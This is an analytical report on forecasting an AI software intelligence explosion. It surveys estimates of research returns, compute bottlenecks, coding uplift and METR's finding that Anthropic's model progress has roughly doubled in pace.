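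This second argument is more useful to forecasters because it concerns horizons that AI will reach before it surpasses people at everything. Testing it requires tasks that take people weeks. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying mainly on time horizons to forecast an Automated Coder. Its forecasters disagreed about d, and they did not know how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If the required horizon is between one month and ten years of work, the uncertainty spans almost seven doublings, or about two and a half years at 131 days per doubling.

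They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers' work, and some to time horizons and AI companies' revenue. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that current uplift is 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

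This forecast extrapolates over so few doublings that it is much less sensitive to the assumptions that caused problems before. If an Automated Coder required an uplift of 32, it would arrive less than four months later. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, it would arrive between two and three months sooner.

However, uplift is harder to measure than time horizons, and its starting value makes a large difference to the forecast. If current uplift is 1.2 instead of 2, the excess over 1 has to double another 2.3 times, which delays the Automated Coder by almost a year.

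## How fast AI research has been getting harder

A software intelligence explosion requires r to be greater than 1. Forecasters usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and shows that it can be wrong by a factor of three. More careful methods need better data than most fields have.

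### Why r is hard to measure

The law of motion has three unknown parameters, δ, λ and β. To estimate them, a researcher needs at least four measurements of software efficiency and the research effort between them, and more measurements if the data are noisy. For most kinds of software, the only published figure is an average growth rate over a decade or two.

A longer data series does little to help separate λ from β if research effort and efficiency rise together. American productivity and the number of American researchers had a correlation of 0.974 between 1948 and 2014. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data worth about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The data can still give the ratio r, but only if research effort drives progress. Bloom and colleagues had used these figures to argue that ideas are getting harder to find, but when Erdil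 and colleagues reanalysed them, they could not rule out that effort had no effect.

It is also unclear whose effort to count. For chess programs, the count could include only the few people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts near zero and grows much faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Ideas also cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to research on image recognition.

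Growth in compute also complicates estimates of r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, the historical r attributes to research effort progress that depended on more compute. Compute would not grow this way in a software intelligence explosion.

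### The best data come from chess

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each update improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted these estimates into efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on the project's shared testing platform. This gave them 255 observations between 2013 and 2024.

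Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the law of motion to the whole series instead gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83.

The two answers differ because simple division works only if efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. With the fitted values, a 23% yearly increase in testing can sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year. Stockfish's efficiency was growing almost three times as fast, and at those rates the fitted equation implies that its growth rate was falling by roughly a sixth each year.

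The estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, which Tadepalli converts into a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. The chess evidence therefore slightly favours slowing progress but does not rule out acceleration. Developers may also test more when progress looks promising, which would make effort partly a result of progress. Each test also uses computing power, so the estimate describes the returns to running more experiments, whereas a software explosion would mainly add researchers.

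### Estimates from a single growth rate

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one growth rate in efficiency. They used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of values for r (0.03 to 37.5) and narrowing it using that growth rate and the number of people publishing in the field.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
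| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions can all be true at once | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, a way of finding the best use of limited resources | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and its efficiency figure is rough. Erdil and colleagues inferred that figure from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and a 2020 paper's conclusion that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware to progress on SAT problems. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result than on these four.

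Two of the rows also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for a takeoff forecast. The vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it costs to run a trained model.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same approach for language models, with published papers as the measure of effort. Their central estimate of r was 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21). For computer vision, it was 1.26 (range 0.73 to 2.09). Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back.

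Ho and Whitfill themselves had little confidence in the data. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. In natural-log units, compute grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. Compute accounted for roughly two thirds of research spending, so they weighted the two accordingly:

growth in effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Training efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, so r is 0.96. The other measure of effort gives 1.89, which puts language models on the opposite side of the threshold. If compute for experiments stops growing and labour contributes only a third of research input, even the higher estimate falls to 0.63.

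Correcting other flaws could raise r. OpenAI draws on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including academia would raise the estimate. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress. No historical data show whether the law of motion would still hold if an AI workforce grew a thousandfold in a few years.

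### Two conditions instead of one

These estimates all treat research effort as a single quantity, so a large enough number of weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model, published in October 2026, therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks, so it rises when AI does a task better or with less compute. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones, draws a similar distinction between the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

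Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

human-only share of tasks = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c · A^η

Here μ (mu) and η (eta) are constants that determine how quickly the human-only share shrinks and how quickly efficiency rises, and c sets the scale. With human staff and chips fixed, an explosion requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

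The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more output on one research task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, so unfinished tasks limit overall progress. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks instantly and at no cost, while people still have to do the other half. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, total research output can then be at most about 6 times what people would achieve alone. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Better efficiency brings a company closer to the limit, but only new capabilities can raise it. With a limit of 370 times, research could accelerate greatly over a long period, even where it can't accelerate forever.

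New capabilities alone can't keep growth from slowing either. A company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. If AI learns to do more tasks but still needs as much compute to run, those 9,000 are spread over more work. The company's research capacity can never exceed 10,000 researchers, while each improvement takes more research than the last, so growth eventually slows.

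### How time horizons measure capability

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has catalogued its own model research in 378 categories, weighted by staff time, but has published only totals. Tadepalli instead infers the human-only share from METR's time horizons, in four steps:

1. He ranks research tasks by how long they take a human expert.
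2. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. He weights each task by its length, so that a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.
4. He assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length cuts the share of work in still longer tasks by the same proportion.

A parameter called the tail index, k, determines that proportion. If h is the time horizon and h₀ is the length at which the Pareto pattern begins, then above h₀

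human-only share = (share at h₀) × (h/h₀)^(−k)

Tadepalli's central value for k is 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4, so AI takes on about 60% of the work people still do.

METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 is a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural-log units. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which a software explosion would not have, so Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. Staff at leading laboratories grew at a rate of 0.86. Together these figures give

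capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. For efficiency, he divides a growth rate of 0.92 by the same 0.86, which gives 1.07.

### An even chance of meeting both conditions

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
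|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and he thinks the historical data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

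The count also doesn't distinguish slight acceleration from rapid acceleration. In his model, with returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate of technology by only about 5%. Returns of 0.93 would lower it by about 5%. At Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models, each doubling would raise the growth rate by 85%.

Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress is also the main source of uncertainty about whether a draw produces an explosion. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance in that outcome, while learing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

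His central rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements. The table's last column shows the efficiency returns that each measurement would give alone.

| What the study measured | Weight | Improvement per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
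| Compute needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language-model training that do not depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

Without the last row, the central estimate would be 1.26 instead of 1.07. That row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but changes that help more in larger training runs contributed all but a factor of about 2.6. If most algorithmic progress comes from learning to use larger machines well, past efficiency gains overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

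The first row comes closest to what the model requires because it concerns the cost of running AI. But it covers only a small set of open models from April 2024 to November 2025, whereas the staffing figures begin in late 2022.

The growth of research effort may be a bigger source of uncertainty than Tadepalli's analysis implies. He considers workforce growth between 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold a year, based on leading laboratories. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If laboratories benefit from everyone's work, the sector-wide figure may be the better one, and using it would raise the estimated efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. Using the top of his range, which allows for growth in compute for experiments, would lower the estimate to 0.8.

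### What happens near full automation

Tadepalli estimated his tail index from the 96 METR tasks that people had been timed completing. Only 15 of these take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. The next table extends the fitted curve to longer horizons and compares it with a tail index of 0.52, the bottom of his range. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the working hours in this sample, and both columns start from that figure.

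| AI's time horizon | Human-only share, k = 1.31 | Human-only share, k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 52% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 36% |
| 32 hours | 5% | 25% |
| 128 hours | 0.8% | 12% |

With the central value, AI that can handle tasks of about three working weeks would leave less than 1% of research to people. That is hard to believe, because some research projects last for months. METR's sample contains few long tasks because they are expensive to time, so it doesn't show that such tasks are rare in real research.

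The fit itself gives a reason for doubt, because in a true Pareto tail k should be about the same whatever the minimum task length. Tadepalli gets 0.52 from tasks longer than one hour, 0.73 from those longer than two and 1.31 from those longer than four. A sample missing its longest tasks would produce a rise like this. If that is the cause, the true k is lower than 1.31.

A lower k alone would not overturn the capability result. With k at 0.52 and his other central values, capability returns are still about 1.4. They are also about 1.4 if only σ is changed, to zero, meaning that no research task can make up for another. With both changes, returns fall to about 0.5, and the tasks people still do eventually slow progress.

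Assuming that μ stays constant is a separate problem, because it implies that the human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If AI became able to do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply, and an explosion would require only efficiency returns above 1, as they were in 56% of draws. If a few tasks, such as choosing a research agenda, could never be automated, the capability condition would fail however fast time horizons had grown before. Tadepalli says that his model is unsuited to full automation, which some experts expect within a few years. The model also treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers as merely more efficient, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

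Assuming constant efficiency returns is just as questionable. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, returns decline steadily as software approaches its limits. If returns started at Tadepalli's 1.07 and declined in the same way, with Davidson and Houlden's median distance to the limits, they would drop below 1 after software had become only about five times as efficient.

### Ideas within AI's reach

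Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research ideas to apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree, while AI can reach only up to a certain height but picks faster and more cheaply. The share of ideas left to find is

q · e^(−H−M) + (1−q) · e^(−H)

where q is the share within AI's reach, and H and M are the amounts of searching that people and machines have done, adjusted for how fast each of them finds ideas.

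If AI searches alone and can reach 60% of the ideas, it leaves 43% of all the ideas unfound at M = 3. Doubling its effort lowers this to 40%, and further effort doesn't lower it any more. People who searched to H = 3 would leave 5%. In this model, a new generation of AI produces a burst of progress and then runs out of ideas it can find. After that, human researchers improve the software at the same percentage rate as before.

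This weakens any forecast that takes r from the history of human research. In the model, human effort has constant returns of the kind the law of motion describes, but the returns to AI effort keep falling until a more capable AI arrives, because even a million copies of the same AI would soon exhaust the ideas that any of them can find.

Cunningham and Shetty supported the model with results available by March 2026. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, a human-designed training method called Muon cut the time by 21%. Two improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. In another project, an AI agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of 11%. AI's reach has clearly grown since then, but these examples cannot show whether each generation of AI still runs out of improvements it can find.

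AI progress can sustain itself in this model if the ideas just above AI's current reach are plentiful enough. Suppose each new idea raises AI's reach by one unit, and each unit contains 1.2 more ideas. Ten new ideas then raise its reach by ten units, which contain 12 ideas, and those lead to 14.4 more. If each unit contains only 0.5 ideas, the first ten lead to 5 and then 2.5. The density may vary with height, so progress could accelerate for several generations and then stall where ideas are sparse.

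Both this model and Tadepalli's limit what extra copies of a weak AI can achieve, but they disagree about what happens once AI can do more. Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant, so only what it can do matters, whereas Tadepalli expects the cost of running AI to be the usual bottleneck. His view fits better if companies are short of chips to run AI researchers, and theirs fits better if the extra AI researchers find nothing new.

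### Experiments that could replace the historical data

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further statistical work on the same historical data would add little, and proposed experiments instead. One would assign researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. This would help separate the effects of researchers and compute, since the amounts of both have historically grown together. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make progress with experiments that use little compute.

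They also wanted to know how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Historical studies cannot control which data and algorithms each developer used, but an experimenter can vary one and hold the other fixed. Gundlach and colleagues showed how informative such control can be by retraining older language models.

To confirm that the results of such experiments hold for the largest models, researchers need a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies also have the best records of research effort. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them to report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. METR (2026) also asked for more data from AI companies in a July note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that two METR researchers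 helped to write. METR considers the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the self-improvement loop.

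## Whether research labour can replace compute

Historical estimates of r come from years in which AI companies were adding both researchers and chips, whereas a software intelligence explosion would add only researchers. Since ideas usually have to be tested in experiments, a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips might have far more ideas than it could test. Better planning would get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow as each improvement took more experiments to find.

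In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he does not expect the objection to hold until the explosion is well under way.

### Three uses of compute

AI developers need compute to train the models they release, to run experiments and to run AI researchers. Ord's version of the law of motion includes only the compute for running AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden also include a fixed amount of compute for experiments. In the AI Futures Model, experiment compute keeps growing.

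AI companies spend a small share of their research and development compute budgets on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went on the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found shares of 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest covers experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final training runs do.

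No company has published how much compute it uses to run AI researchers. The Decoder reports that the share of OpenAI's compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, so it started below 1%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually use 5–10% of its compute to run its AIs and 35% for research experiments. On those figures, a company short of compute for experiments could not solve the problem by running fewer AI researchers, because shutting them all down would give its experiments at most 29% more compute.

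### How σ limits the gains from labour

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function, which the AI Futures Model also uses:

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and α is the weight of compute. Here σ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other, unlike Tadepalli's σ, which concerned substitution between research tasks.

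Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2L/(1+L). A hundredfold increase in labour raises output to 200/101, or 1.98 times its original level, and no amount of labour can more than double it. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and the same increase raises output to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30 times its original level.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Limit |
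|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one limits output. Above 1, they are substitutes. The value of σ also changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. If α is the weight of compute, progress keeps accelerating in the long run only if

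- λ > β, when σ is above 1
- (1−α)λ > β, when σ is exactly 1
- β < 0, when σ is below 1

The first condition is the usual one, that r exceed 1. The last is much stricter, because it requires improvements to get easier to find as software advances. When σ is below 1, research output approaches a limit no matter how many AI researchers there are, so nothing else could sustain the acceleration. A burst of rapid progress is still possible before that limit, and at a σ of 0.83 research could become many times faster before the shortage of compute held it back.

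Sceptics at Epoch AI borrowed a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed. Davidson says that estimates from the wider economy imply limits of between 2 and 100 times. He gives several reasons not to apply them to AI research:

- The ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold in these studies, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more.
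- The studies measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to find a higher σ, perhaps because firms invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed figures, but they do not provide a better estimate. Davidson's own range for σ, from about 0.83 to 1, comes largely from his judgement, informed by talking to AI researchers, that a limit below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is fairly implausible. He says values within this range give similar forecasts for the early stages of an explosion. But with a thousand times the labour, output rises about 10-fold at the bottom of the range and 32-fold at the top. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware,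 at 10–40%.

### Estimating σ from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They used data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

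ln(research compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose the ratio of wages to compute prices doubles. If σ is 2, the company will use four times as much compute per employee, so compute takes up a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share shrinks.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies' spending shifted towards it. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is therefore high, at 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 in a simulation that allows for errors in the data.

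The baseline assumes that a researcher needs no more compute when the company's largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with those models. It replaces research compute with the number of experiments that a company can run near the frontier:

number of experiments = x · research compute / training compute

Here x allows for smaller experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000. Because the largest models grew quickly, the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with staff. In this version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 in the simulation). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable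 from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
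| Local wages used to correct for other influences on prices and staffing | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the baseline estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Its standard error is about 0.1, so it does not establish that research labour and compute are complements either.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes research from training. If everything except final training runs counts as research, Epoch AI's estimate implies a research-to-training ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

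A changing ratio would bias σ, whereas the constant in the equation would absorb the error from a ratio that was wrong but fixed. There is some evidence that the ratio changes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

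The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs, never changes. Research compute then drops out of the calculation, and the estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with wages, compute prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

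Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their baseline estimate and the one that accounts for training compute. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, the two estimates should have agreed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

### Getting more from the same chips

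AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute by learning from smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson point out in their report for Forethought that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Davidson adds that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, yet software progress did not slow.

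The GPT-4 result shows that developers can predict how a chosen design will perform at a larger scale. It does not show that they can find the best design for large models by testing small ones. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most past efficiency gains depended on scale suggests that this is harder. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which better software helps only if there is enough training compute to use it:

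capability = min(A, T) · T

A is software efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing.

Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, output in the production function doubles whatever the value of σ, so the condition for an explosion is again λ > β.

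This reply is strong if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability. But a company that uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models also has to experiment on more capable models. Whitfill and Wu note that better software then doesn't change the number of frontier experiments the company can run, because it makes the experiments and the largest training run more efficient by the same proportion. The company could keep experimenting on weaker models, but it would again have to hope that the results carried over to more capable ones.

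AI might also choose and run experiments better than people do. It could find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear and compare each result with all earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite some direct evidence that AI's choices are improving. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison does not measure how much compute the better decisions would save.

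Avoiding useless experiments can raise research productivity only up to a limit. If a laboratory learns something from 5 of every 100 experiments, perfect selection would make its research 20 times as productive, but any larger gain would require experiments that are each more informative.

Finally, companies could shift towards research that needs less compute, such as improving prompts, fine-tuning (brief further training of an existing model) and scaffolds. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in a particular field as much as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times. Davidson argues that only one such route has to work, because AI researchers would concentrate on whichever made the best use of their labour.

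Some of these routes may soon reach their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses chips at 50% efficiency and so can become at most twice as efficient. They also show how improving one part of a system can bring only limited gains if another part does not improve. Suppose a system has two components that each use 1 unit of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute used falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the system becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, as in the example with a σ of 0.5.

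Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to account for the shortage of compute. The adjusted range extends well below the threshold of 1.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Since nobody knows how labour and compute combine, Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable. A shortage of compute for experiments would show up as a smaller gain. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

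- **Returns to research.** They set this at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year.
- **The effect of AI capability on research effort.** They found almost no direct evidence for this.
- **The effect of software efficiency on capability.** They estimate this at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

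The unknown quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. One point is the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff reported in a more recent survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, not the experiments that research also requires. But they expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves,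 so the result does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

They also suggest estimating the effect from budgets. If a company divides its money efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much a proportional increase in their number would add to research. Multiplying that share by the value of greater capability relative to greater numbers, which older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3, gives the effect of one more point on the index. With a share of 10%, each point would add 1.5% to 3%. This is far below the 9% from the survey, so either the staff overestimated their gains or the older studies undervalue capability. To reach the threshold on the budget-based estimate, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers.

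### Varying labour and compute separately

Ho and Whitfill's proposed trial of random compute budgets would measure σ more directly if the company also varied each team's labour. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but acknowledge it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of the number of people. Companies could also ask research managers, at even lower cost, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

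Doubling the labour would reveal little about σ, however. With equal weights and fixed compute, it raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish these results, and ordinary variation between teams would probably hide the differences in an experiment. Increasing labour a hundredfold would multiply output by about 2, 10 or 30 respectively, and these results are much easier to tell apart. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give some teams a hundred times as much AI labour while keeping their compute for experiments the same.

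The company would also have to repeat the trial with models of several sizes to find out which of Whitfill and Wu's versions is more accurate. If teams need ten times as much compute to make the same progress on models ten times as large, the number of frontier experiments is the right measure. The baseline version is more accurate if teams need little extra compute because results from small models carry over to larger ones.

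## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Only AI companies can run controlled trials of how much AI labour adds to their research, but outsiders can check whether progress has sped up as those companies have come to rely on AI. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounts for most of the increase.

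### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models.

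METR did see the internal models' benchmark scores, which affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the internal models included, a lasting acceleration looks more likely.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

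| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it is. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

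METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so METR was mainly observing AI helping people.

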